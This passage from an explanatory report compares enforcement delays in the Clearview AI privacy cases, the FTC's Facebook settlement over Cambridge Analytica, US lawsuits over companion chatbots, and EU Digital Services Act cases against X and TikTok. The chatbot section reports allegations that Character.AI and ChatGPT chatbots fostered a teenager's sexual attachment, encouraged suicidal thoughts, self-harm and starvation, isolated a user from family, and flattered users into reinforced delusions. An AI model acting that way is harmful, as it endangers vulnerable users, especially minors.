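| 10 February 2022 | Italy orders deletion and fines it €20 million | 25 | over 10 billion |
| 23 May 2022 | UK orders deletion and fines it £7.5 million | 28 | over 20 billion |
| 13 July 2022 | Greece orders deletion and fines it €20 million | 30 | – |
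| 17 October 2022 | France fines it €20 million | 33 | – |
| 13 April 2023 | France adds €5.2 million for non-compliance | 39 | – |
| 10 May 2023 | Austria finds a breach, without a fine | 40 | over 30 billion |
| 16 May 2024 | Netherlands orders it to end its violations and fines it €30.5 million | 52 | over 30 billion |
| October 2025 | noyb files a criminal complaint in Austria | 69 | over 60 billion |

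Around the time of the Australian order, Clearview's chief executive was boasting of more than 10 billion images, according to Gizmodo's *Clearview AI Forced to Cease Data Scraping Operations in Australia*. Four years later, The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the company claimed more than 60 billion. By these counts, Clearview added most of its database after the first binding order. The counts are mostly Clearview's own, however, and a larger number helps it sell searches. Nobody outside the company has published an independent count. The totals also cover the whole world and include many pictures of the same people.

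The authorities were not especially slow. France issued its first order less than seven months after the complaint of May 2021, Italy fined Clearview after eight and a half months, and Greece did so after thirteen and a half. Clearview has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each country could decide without circulating a draft or waiting for the Board. The case was also simpler than Meta's, because Clearview had not asked for consent and mostly did not reply. But with no European office, Clearview also has no bank account or equipment in Europe for the authorities to seize.

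### What Clearview paid and obeyed

By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of its EU fines and appeared not to have deleted European data, according to a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Greece had trouble delivering its decision to the company. It sent the papers through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that no representative of Clearview had come to collect them. Italy tried the same route and received no answer. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that in April 2025 Italy was asking the US Federal Trade Commission to help formally notify the company of a fine more than three years old.

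Delivery would not have been enough to collect the fines. According to a 2021 study for the Board, the United States, like many countries, does not treat foreign administrative fines as binding, and no treaty obliges it to collect them. The Greek authority told Solomon it could not begin to collect its fine because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. One Greek official said the authority had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum penalty to "name and shame" the company.

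Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no premises or customers in the EU. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reported that when the Netherlands fined Clearview, the company's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". The first claim is doubtful because the GDPR expressly covers some companies outside the EU, and the second because Clearview had declined to use its right to object. However, the decision has so far proved unenforceable.

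Clearview also said it could not obey an order limited to one country. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that the company could not tell from a photo whether someone was French, so it could not pick out French residents for deletion. This is partly true, but when Clearview faced lawsuits in Illinois in 2020, it told a court that it was blocking photos whose location data placed them in that state. It could presumably have made a similar rough attempt for France.

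Australia had no more success with its deletion order. Clearview challenged the order in a tribunal, which found that the company had broken several privacy principles. Clearview withdrew its challenge in August 2023, before the tribunal could specify remedies, so the original order remains in force. The OAIC (2024) announced a year later that the Australian privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, had decided against spending more resources on investigating whether Clearview had complied.

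The pressure affected where Clearview sold its product. The OAIC (2021) reports that some Australian police forces tried it between October 2019 and March 2020, and that the company claimed to have stopped offering it to them soon after the investigation began. Sweden fined its police in February 2021 for using the software. The Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they are not allowed to use it. National authorities can act against these customers, so they could stop much of the local use even though Clearview kept collecting images of faces.

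### The British appeals

In Europe, Clearview went to court only in the United Kingdom, where the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had fined it and ordered it to delete residents' data. Clearview did not have to comply with the order while its appeal was pending, which is the normal rule under British law. Google, by contrast, had to change its search page within 90 days despite its appeals.

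In October 2023, the first tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction over Clearview because the company served foreign police and government agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025, accepting three of the ICO's four grounds. It found that Clearview's use of the images was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, and that working for foreign agencies did not exempt the company from the law. It returned the case to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. In December, it allowed Clearview to appeal again, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

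The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It first had to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. If it does, its appeal fails, as Privacy International argued in a submission described in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). If it does not, the court has to decide whether Clearview's work relates closely enough to its customers' monitoring for the law to apply, and whether Clearview is exempt because those customers are foreign states. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argued that having to delete the data could end its business.

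The court had apparently not ruled by early December, four and a half years after the fine. All three appeals so far have concerned the ICO's power to act. Even if the ICO wins, the first tribunal will still have to consider whether Clearview broke the law and how large the fine should be.

### Where courts can reach the company

American courts have jurisdiction over Clearview, and a settlement in one case changed its business. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued it in Illinois in May 2020 under a state law on biometric data. Two years later, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. It may still sell to police forces and federal agencies outside Illinois, and the settlement did not shrink the database. People seeking compensation have waited longer. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out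 a settlement of their claims because nobody had properly represented the nationwide group (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

European authorities are now looking for individuals they can act against instead of the company. The Dutch authority has been investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes, noyb asked prosecutors in October 2025 to act against the company and its managers, who could face prison, especially if they travelled to Europe. Neither effort is known to have produced a penalty. In September 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) described a new tool that could follow a face search with automated research on the person's background and associates.

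## Cambridge Analytica and companion chatbots under US consumer law

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges, 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal made international headlines. The first lawsuit to blame a companion chatbot for a teenager's suicide was filed in October 2024. By early December 2026, more than 25 months later, no American court or regulator appears to have ruled that a chatbot maker broke the law in such a case. The FTC could rely on an order that had bound Facebook since 2012, but it had no such order against Character.AI or OpenAI, the companies in the best-known chatbot cases.

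### How the data left Facebook

Until 2015, an app on Facebook could collect data from the people who installed it and from their friends, who might never have heard of it. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, created a personality quiz app. From mid-2014 he used it to gather data for Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that profiled voters for American election campaigns. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan might have obtained data on up to 87 million people.

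*The Guardian* reported on 11 December 2015 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook removed the app and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. It did not tell the people affected, and the FTC announced no investigation. On 17 March 2018 the *New York Times* and *The Observer* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and reported that copies of the data still existed. Nine days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating.

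| Starting point | Date | Time to the settlement of 24 July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Kogan creates the app | 2013 | about 6 years |
| Collection for Cambridge Analytica begins | mid-2014 | about 5 years |
| First press report | 11 December 2015 | 3 years 7 months |
| Worldwide exposure | 17 March 2018 | 1 year 4 months |

The last figure is the one usually cited, and Fairplay's *FTC Facebook Settlement Sells Out Kids* also refers to a 16-month investigation. It is a fair measure of how fast the FTC worked once it started. But the harm was already public in December 2015, and the FTC was then supervising Facebook under the 2012 order, so it had more reason than most readers to follow up the *Guardian* story.

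The settlement also needed a judge's approval, which came on 23 April 2020, so the first binding federal order came 25 months after the 2018 exposure. The British privacy regulator had fined Facebook after seven months, in October 2018, but the fine was only £500,000, the maximum under pre-GDPR law.

Neither authority stopped the data harvesting. In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps a year to adjust, and Kogan did most of his collecting during that year. The FTC alleged that Facebook privately let some favoured developers keep access longer, in some cases until 2018.

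### What the 2012 order made possible

The FTC had first accused Facebook in 2011 of misleading people about how much data it shared with outside apps and how far they could control this, according to *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019). Facebook settled without paying anything, as is usual for a first breach of Section 5. The resulting order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and the extent to which it shared that information (Help Net Security, *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*). The order also required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years.

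In 2019 the maximum penalty for breaking such an order was $42,530 per violation. Facebook's $5 billion penalty equals the maximum for about 118,000 violations, while the Cambridge Analytica data alone covered up to 87 million people. It is uncertain how a court would have counted the violations, but Facebook risked a far larger penalty at trial. The Benton Institute's *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and Sweeping New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook* reports that the penalty was almost 20 times the previous world record for a privacy or data security case.

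The FTC also accused Facebook of a new deception that the order did not cover. Consumer Finance Monitor (2019) reported that users had given Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and Facebook used the numbers for advertising. On its own, that charge would probably have led to promises and no fine, as the 2011 case did.

The order did not help the FTC find the breach. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017, a period that includes the *Guardian* report, and concluded that they were working effectively. The order did make the breach expensive for Facebook once journalists had exposed it.

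### What the settlement left alone

The FTC's three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it (Common Dreams, 2019). The majority defended it partly because of the time litigation would take. Simons and colleagues argued that the penalty and new restrictions far exceeded what the FTC could expect from litigation that would end "years from now".

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) replied that the violations followed directly from Facebook's business of selling advertising based on users' behaviour, which the settlement did not restrict. Facebook could still decide how much privacy its users should have, and its executives received what Chopra called blanket immunity, according to JD Supra. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, would have taken Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to court.

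The settlement also resolved every consumer protection claim under Section 5 that the FTC had known of before 12 June 2019, including those unrelated to Cambridge Analytica. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) saw no reason for this and warned that it would block action on other problems. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, feared that Facebook would escape claims that it had manipulated children into making in-game purchases.

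The penalty was substantial relative to Facebook's size. The company's 2018 revenue was nearly $56 billion (MPR News, 2019), so it paid about 9% of a year's revenue, more than twice the maximum under the GDPR. Zuckerberg also had to certify personally that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and he could face criminal penalties for a false certification. The dissenters' objection to the release of other claims is harder to answer. The FTC got money and restrictions years earlier than it would have through a trial, but it gave up claims it had never tested and got no admission from Facebook.

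Timothy Kelly, the judge who approved the deal, wrote that the allegations called the adequacy of American privacy law into question. In December 2019, when 45 states were already investigating Facebook, Chopra told state attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*).

In May 2023, the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of violating the 2020 order and proposed barring the company from profiting from minors' data. Meta sued to stop the proceeding.

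### Teenagers and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot simulates a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets people design characters and talk to them for hours. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can take on the same role if a user confides in it.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired them in 2024. Google denies any role in developing the chatbots (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve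 themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a farewell note. OpenAI answered in court that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. No court appears to have decided which account is right.

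Only the user and the company can see these conversations, so the harm often became public only when a family searched a dead child's phone and then went to court. Setzer's family sued eight months after his death, and Raine's sued after four and a half. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who also used Character.AI, died before either of them, in November 2023, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. Other cases may never have become public.

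Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred Garcia's claims. In May 2025, seven months after she sued, a federal judge allowed most of them to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, before the trial scheduled for that November. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against makers of AI companions. A settlement can compensate a family much sooner than a verdict, but it leaves no finding that another family or a regulator could use.

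### What the companies changed on their own

Character.AI announced new safeguards on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and activity reports for parents the following March. These steps may not have been enough. Kentucky's attorney general has cited chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or cut themselves. In March 2025, a user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. Horwitz cautions that the circumstances in which users produced the cited chats are unclear, and Kentucky has not given the ages of all the users.

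On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. If the age checks worked, minors lost access to open-ended chat by that date, 13 months after the first suit. By then the company faced lawsuits from several families, an FTC inquiry and a new California law, so it is unclear which of them was decisive.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter protections, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

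### Families and states move before the FTC

| Date | Who acted | Step | Months since the first suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia | Sues Character.AI and Google | – |
| 9 December 2024 | Texas families | Sue the same companies | 2 |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents | Sue OpenAI | 10 |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC | Demands information from seven companies | 11 |
| 13 October 2025 | California | Enacts a companion chatbot law | 12 |
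| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky | Sues Character.AI | 15 |
| June 2026 | Florida | Sues OpenAI | about 20 |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states | Sue OpenAI | 24 |
| October 2026 | FTC | Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | 24 |

Several states began investigating Character.AI because of Garcia's suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Texas announced an inquiry in December 2024, nine months before the FTC demanded information.

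In September 2025, the FTC sent demands for information to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested companion chatbots, limited children's use and made money from conversations. The companies had to answer, but the FTC used a power intended for studies, and the demands did not require them to change their products. The demands do not appear to have led to a case against a companion chatbot maker so far.

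The FTC had gone further with Snap, again helped by an earlier order. While checking Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement, officials examined My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about risks to young users to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, had opposed the referral, and the department does not appear to have sued. The existing order gave the FTC a reason to investigate early but did not make up for a lack of political support.

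A broader federal investigation began in the summer of 2026, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) revealed it on 30 September. Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards in general. The FTC is still gathering evidence two years after Garcia sued.

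California's legislators acted faster than any enforcer. A senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for an order to stop it and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so, as Mills points out, they need not wait for a regulator.

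SB 243 probably passed quickly in part because its requirements were modest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had lobbied hard against. That bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers. SB 243 came too late for Setzer's and Raine's families, who had to rely on older law about defective products and negligence.

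Kentucky was the first state to sue a companion chatbot company. The state alleges that Character.AI designed its product to entice children and put engagement before their wellbeing. Much of the complaint was redacted until October 2026, when the attorney general filed an unredacted version. Character.AI did not immediately comment to Reuters on the complaint, but has said that it prioritises users' safety. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine also took the company to court in May 2026.

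The parties to Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent the first summer disputing where to try it. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). In October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, perhaps to avoid a similar dispute. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

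OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that no system could be perfect and that any rules should apply to the whole industry. The company introduced the main protections after Raine's death, and the states will have to prove what ChatGPT did before and after that change.

These cases were still open on 5 December 2026, 33 months after Setzer's death and almost 20 months after Raine's. Kentucky had been in court for 11 months and Florida for about six. Counting from the first family's suit over each chatbot, the delay had already passed 25 months for Character.AI and 15 months for ChatGPT.

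### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A bankruptcy filing freezes private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue suits that enforce consumer protection law, but they have to claim any money they win alongside the other creditors. Cambridge Analytica also went bankrupt, in May 2018, and had long been closed when the FTC ruled in December 2019 that it had deceived Facebook users.

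Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court nine conditions for any buyer. These included effective age checks and the removal of characters that posed as therapists, doctors or lawyers (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). They counted 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. The states stressed that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

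Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions. At the states' urging, the court then ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of users' data, Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*. The order is binding, but the ombudsman can only advise. The order concerns the sale of the chats and makes no finding about what the chatbots did to teenagers.

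Smirks and Pangs, an investor group, won the auction for Character.AI with a bid of just over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the new owner. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves these terms, a bankruptcy judge will have imposed the first binding limit on minors' accounts at Character.AI. Unless the judge adds conditions, the limit will cover only existing accounts, and the new owner could let teenagers sign up again.

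## X and TikTok Lite under the Digital Services Act

According to Jóźwiak's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, legislators put the European Commission in charge of the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act partly to avoid the slow enforcement seen under the GDPR. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, against X (formerly Twitter), in December 2025, just over three years after the harm began. In April 2024, however, TikTok took only a week after the Commission's first formal questions to suspend a scheme that paid people to watch videos.

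### Blue checkmarks for sale

From 2009, Twitter gave a blue checkmark to well-known people and organisations after confirming that they controlled the account. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and on 9 November it began giving the same mark to anyone who paid $7.99 a month. Impostors bought checkmarks to pose as the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly. Twitter paused sales after two days and resumed them in December with extra conditions, such as a verified phone number.

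Staff still checked applications, but the European Commission calculates in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that they could have spent at most about 80 seconds on each. It also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed the mark still required proof of identity.

The press reported the impersonations immediately, so onset and exposure fell in the same week. But the Act's duties for the largest platforms did not yet apply. The Commission designated Twitter as a very large platform on 25 April 2023, and the duties began four months later, on 28 August, after Twitter had become X. Among them were new duties to keep a searchable public archive of advertisements and to give qualified researchers access to public data. X had closed its programme for academic researchers that spring.

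| Period | Approximate length | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 – August 2023 | 9½ months | The Act did not yet apply to Twitter |
| August – December 2023 | 3½ months | First questions to X |
| December 2023 – July 2024 | 7 months | Investigation up to the preliminary findings |
| July – September 2024 | 2½ months | X's lawyers read the file and replied |
| September 2024 – December 2025 | 14 months | The Commission assessed the reply and wrote its decision |
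| December 2025 – July 2026 | 7 months | X drew up an action plan and the Commission accepted it |

The early stages went quickly. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 and sent X preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. In between, it met X's representatives four times, interviewed researchers and tested the site.

X had until 9 August to reply, but its lawyers objected to the way they had to read the evidence. The Commission let outside advisers read all of the file's roughly 3,800 documents for five days, on offline computers in a "data room" at its offices, and forbade them to discuss the documents elsewhere. The advisers asked for copies they could show to X. The Commission took six weeks to answer and refused most of the request, explaining that it had never had to apply the legal test for such access. It extended the deadline twice, and X replied on 26 September.

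The Commission then took 14 months to reach a decision, longer than all the earlier stages of the formal procedure combined. Its own chronology lists few events from this period. In February 2025, X asked for feedback on its reply, and the Commission answered that it was still investigating. In March, X and Musk's AI company, xAI, came under a single parent company, so the Commission had to reconsider which companies to hold responsible. It sent questions about this in June and received the answers within three weeks.

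X also showed European users a banner about the checkmark from May to September 2025. The Commission did not think that a temporary notice, shown to each user once, ended the deception. It also had to answer X's many objections in a decision of about 180 pages. All this took work, but it hardly seems enough to account for 14 months.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the checkmark, the inadequate advertising archive and the obstacles X had created for researchers. It found that all three breaches had lasted at least 27 months and were still going on. It treated the newness of the Act as a reason for a lower fine.

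### After the fine

The decision gave X 90 working days to stop deceiving users with the checkmark. For the archive and researchers' access, X only had to submit an action plan in that time. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

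The Board concluded on 15 June 2026 that the plan was insufficient overall, largely because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission still accepted it a month later, after clarifying several points that X had to take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). If X takes the full six months, researchers will have to wait until January 2027 for the access the Act requires, more than 40 months after the duty began.

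The plan does not cover the checkmark. The checkmark deadline passed in spring 2026, but the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 24 July, includes neither a penalty for missing it nor a finding that X had complied.

X's companies and Musk brought three court cases against the decision on 16 February 2026, the first challenge to a fine under the Act, as heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reported. The parent company, X.AI Holdings, set out eight grounds, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). It argues, among other things, that the Commission never designated it under the Act, denied it full access to the file and fined it for a period before it existed. The last argument could reduce what X.AI Holdings owes without affecting the finding that X broke the law.

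On 24 September the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in court. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make such laws and plenty of evidence for its case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

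Such a challenge does not normally suspend the duty to comply. The General Court took more than four years to rule on Google's challenge to the Shopping decision, and at a similar pace it would rule on X's in 2030.

### Paid to watch

TikTok Lite is a slimmed-down version of the TikTok app. TikTok introduced it in France and Spain in spring 2024 with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage compulsive use, especially among children. TikTok replied that only adults could collect rewards and that it limited how much they could earn each day by watching videos.

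The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. On 17 April 2024 the Commission asked TikTok for its assessment of TikTok Lite and gave it 24 hours to provide it. Five days later, the Commission still did not have the assessment, so it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the app's rewards by an interim order. TikTok suspended them on 24 April, so the Commission did not need to issue the order.

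On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the ban. This was the first case under the Act to close. The commitments came 105 days after the case opened, but the programme had in effect stopped within two days of the opening.

### Why the rewards stopped so quickly

TikTok's willingness to make commitments cannot explain why the TikTok Lite case was settled in 105 days, because TikTok also made commitments in a case that took 655 days. That case concerned TikTok's advertising archive, a subject the X decision also covered. The Commission opened the archive case in February 2024 and accepted the commitments on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X. BEUC welcomed both outcomes in *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025).

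One difference is that the rewards were new and easy to separate from the rest of the product. TikTok could switch them off in two countries without rebuilding anything, and few people relied on them. A platform has to redesign an archive that works badly, and the Commission has to check whether the new version works.

The missing risk assessment also simplified the Commission's case. The Commission could act on TikTok's failure to prepare a required document before the launch, without first proving that the rewards were addictive, which would have taken studies and experts. X also missed the deadline for its first risk assessment, 28 August 2023, and submitted it 17 days later after a letter from the Commission. But by then the paid checkmarks had been on sale for months, and the assessment was due for the whole service, so its absence was no reason to suspend any particular feature.

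TikTok also had little to lose. It was testing the programme in two of the EU's 27 countries, and by giving it up TikTok avoided a fine and a finding that it had broken the law. But X earned money from its subscriptions, and Musk had publicly promoted the new checkmarks as an end to a system of "lords & peasants".

How much a company stood to lose by removing a feature probably mattered more than how easily it could remove it. X chose not to stop calling barely checked accounts "verified", one of the changes the Commission eventually called for, even though this would not have required rebuilding its site. The threat of an interim order, which led TikTok to withdraw its feature quickly, might therefore have led to a court case with X.

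### Two more fines and the cases still open

The Commission imposed two more fines in 2026, both on online marketplaces: €200 million on Temu on 28 May and €550 million on AliExpress on 20 July. In its preliminary findings, it had said that both companies were doing too little about the risk that traders would sell illegal products on their sites. AliExpress had also made binding commitments on other matters in June 2025.

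| Case | Opening | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Months from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | Commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3½ |
| AliExpress, other matters | 14 March 2024 | Commitments, 18 June 2025 | 15 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 |
| TikTok, advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | Commitments, 5 December 2025 | 21½ |
| X, checkmark, archive and data | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 23½ |
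| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | Open | more than 31 |
| TikTok, design and minors | 19 February 2024 | Open | more than 33 |

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later, on 3 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), users in the EU had seen millions of these advertisements billions of times. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who appeared to have grown rich from an investment. Users who clicked usually landed on a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

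The Commission alleges that the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and that Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk. It wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and share warnings with banks.

In the three cases that ended in fines, the Commission took 10 to 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision. At that rate, it would decide on the scam advertisements between October 2027 and May 2028, about three and a half to four years after opening the case. It had already sent Meta three other sets of preliminary findings, the first in October 2025, and has not yet decided any of them.

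The main TikTok case was opened more than two months before Meta's. In 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive features such as endless scrolling (February), the protection of minors (July) and "rabbit holes" (November). Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a rabbit hole as a run of similar recommended videos, for example about sadness or body image, that can harm the viewer's mental health.

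Rabbit holes are hard to prove because each video may be harmless and comply with TikTok's rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined TikTok's risk report for 2025. TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos but does not disclose how much repetition it allows. It supports its estimate of the remaining risk with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. Those figures do not measure how many permitted videos on the same sad theme a teenager sees in a row.

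The Commission opened a separate TikTok case in December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. By late July 2026, it had issued no preliminary findings in that case. It had also issued none in the part of the X case that deals with illegal content and other risks to society, which had been open for more than two and a half years. In January 2026, the Commission also began investigating X's chatbot, Grok.

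### Why it takes so long

The Commission had no earlier decisions or judgments to build on, which slowed the X case in small ways, such as the six weeks it spent on the lawyers' request for documents. But newness was probably not the main cause of delay, because later cases were not consistently faster. Temu's was faster, at 19 months, but AliExpress's took 28 months and ended seven months after the X decision. The subject of a case seems to matter more. The Commission reached preliminary findings against X in seven months on fairly concrete duties, while those on TikTok's rabbit holes took more than 32 months because it first had to work out what an adequate assessment of that risk would look like.

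Fear of losing in court is another common explanation for the delay. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reports that a Commission official described enforcement in early 2025 as "slow but sure", since mistakes could lead to long and expensive appeals. X's court cases, which include complaints about access to the file, suggest that the worry was justified. Fear of appeals explains careful drafting, but not a long search for evidence against X. The decision describes the alleged breaches as "self-explanatory" and states that the Commission relied mainly on evidence it had gathered itself.

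Staffing probably affected every case. Jóźwiak notes that the Commission had to build its enforcement capacity almost from scratch, and that by autumn 2025 it had sent more than 70 requests for information and opened 14 proceedings. While X's reply was pending, the Commission opened cases against Temu and four pornography sites, and a third against TikTok. An overstretched team might well have left X's file untouched for months, but officials also chose to start new cases before finishing the one closest to a decision.

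That choice raised the suspicion that the Commission was avoiding a clash with the US government. Donald Trump won the US presidential election six weeks after X replied, and members of his administration attacked the Act as censorship. In April 2025, anonymous sources expected a fine by the summer. The EU and the United States reached a trade agreement in July and published the details in August. The Commission issued the fine in December. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said that the Commission should not be "provocative" towards the United States, but the Commission repeatedly denied that the Act was up for negotiation.

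The evidence for political delay is circumstantial and concerns one case. If the anonymous sources were right about the original plan, politics could have added about four to six months. Politics cannot explain the general pace, because cases against Chinese companies have taken just as long. AliExpress's case took longer than X's, and TikTok's has been open longer than Meta's.

Jóźwiak argues that central enforcement has become a weakness because the Commission is a political body and more exposed to pressure than an independent regulator would be. Ireland's data protection authority is independent, but its first decisions on Meta's advertising took more than twice as long as the Commission's first decision on X.

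## Italy's emergency orders against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

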